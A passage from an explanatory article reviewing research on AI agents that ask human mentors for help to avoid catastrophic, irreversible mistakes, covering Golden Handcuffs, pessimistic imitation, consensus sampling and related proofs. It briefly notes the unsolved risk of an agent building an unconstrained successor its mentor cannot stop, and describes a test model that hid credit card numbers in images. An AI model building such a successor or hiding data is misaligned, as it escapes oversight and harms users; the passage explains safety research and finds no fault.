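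Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may also be unable to achieve good outcomes that require superhuman performance, since its mentors cannot achieve them. More adventurous mentors might help, if someone could verify that they were safe. Another unsolved problem is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### What the designs cost

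Neither design can yet run at scale. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, and even a version that guarded only against events a program can recognise quickly would be very slow. Cohen and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards this. But where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this approach without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

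Both designs also need someone available to help. Even if all this worked, Cohen and colleagues write that their paper has "no roadmap to A+ performance". They aim for an agent that is moderately superhuman and avoids catastrophe.

### Simpler versions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review several simpler agents, built by other researchers, that ask for help. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a program to predict an imitator's errors, and their agent asked for help when the predicted error was too high. Menda and colleagues (2019) built an agent that also handed control to the demonstrator when a group of imitators disagreed, and found that this made it more robust. Hoque and colleagues (2021) kept the person in control until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold, which increased the total number of requests but reduced the number of interruptions. All these experiments used environments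 that restart after a failure, so they did not test whether the agents could avoid irreversible mistakes.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that works with existing generative models. The user assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. A program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

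(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all their probabilities)

If the program rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. With two models, s = 1 and R = 1, the program does what the pessimistic imitator does, except that it gives no answer where the imitator would ask. On the wet floor, it would fail to answer 50% of the time. With R = 3, this falls to 12.5%, and the program still never brushes past the vase.

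Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would produce a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 produced none across 30 prompts. With R = 1 it gave no answer for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it answered all of them. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree so rarely on long answers that the method would almost never respond. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method so that it excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

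An agent can also judge whether a situation is new by its distance from earlier ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that a mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. They prove that in the worst case, an agent must still either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the rate of requests and the extra risk compared with the mentor tend to zero.

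*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward. The total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this limits the average loss per step over a million steps to about 3% of the maximum reward with one feature and 53% with ten. The method avoids difficult Bayesian calculations, but the guarantee is weak for complicated tasks.

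### People can judge more than they can do

A limit based on what people would do may forbid too much, because people can recognise good results that they could not have produced. Experts misjudged AlphaGo's move 37, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won the game. Mathematicians can check a proof that none of them would have found. A commenter on Cohen and colleagues' paper argued that AI systems can reach normal goals in many abnormal ways. The commenter said that limiting them to human-like behaviour works only until people want something they could not do themselves.

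The objection is strongest when only the result matters, as with a checked proof. Limiting the agent's behaviour then reduces performance and adds little safety. The objection is weaker when the method can do harm that can't be seen in the result. Someone who receives a tray on time may not know that the robot broke a vase on the way. Judging the result afterwards is also too late to prevent permanent damage.

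Demonstrating a safe action can also require less knowledge than judging which actions are unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with an earlier method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a trained program can take over. That person must recognise every catastrophic action in advance, while their agent's mentor only has to know one safe thing to do.

An agent that asks for help can sometimes outperform its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can eventually earn the highest possible reward with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses about the world. Under these conditions, a mentor who would play a move like move 37 once in 10,000 times could eventually lead the agent to it, but the proof does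 not cover a mentor who would never play it.
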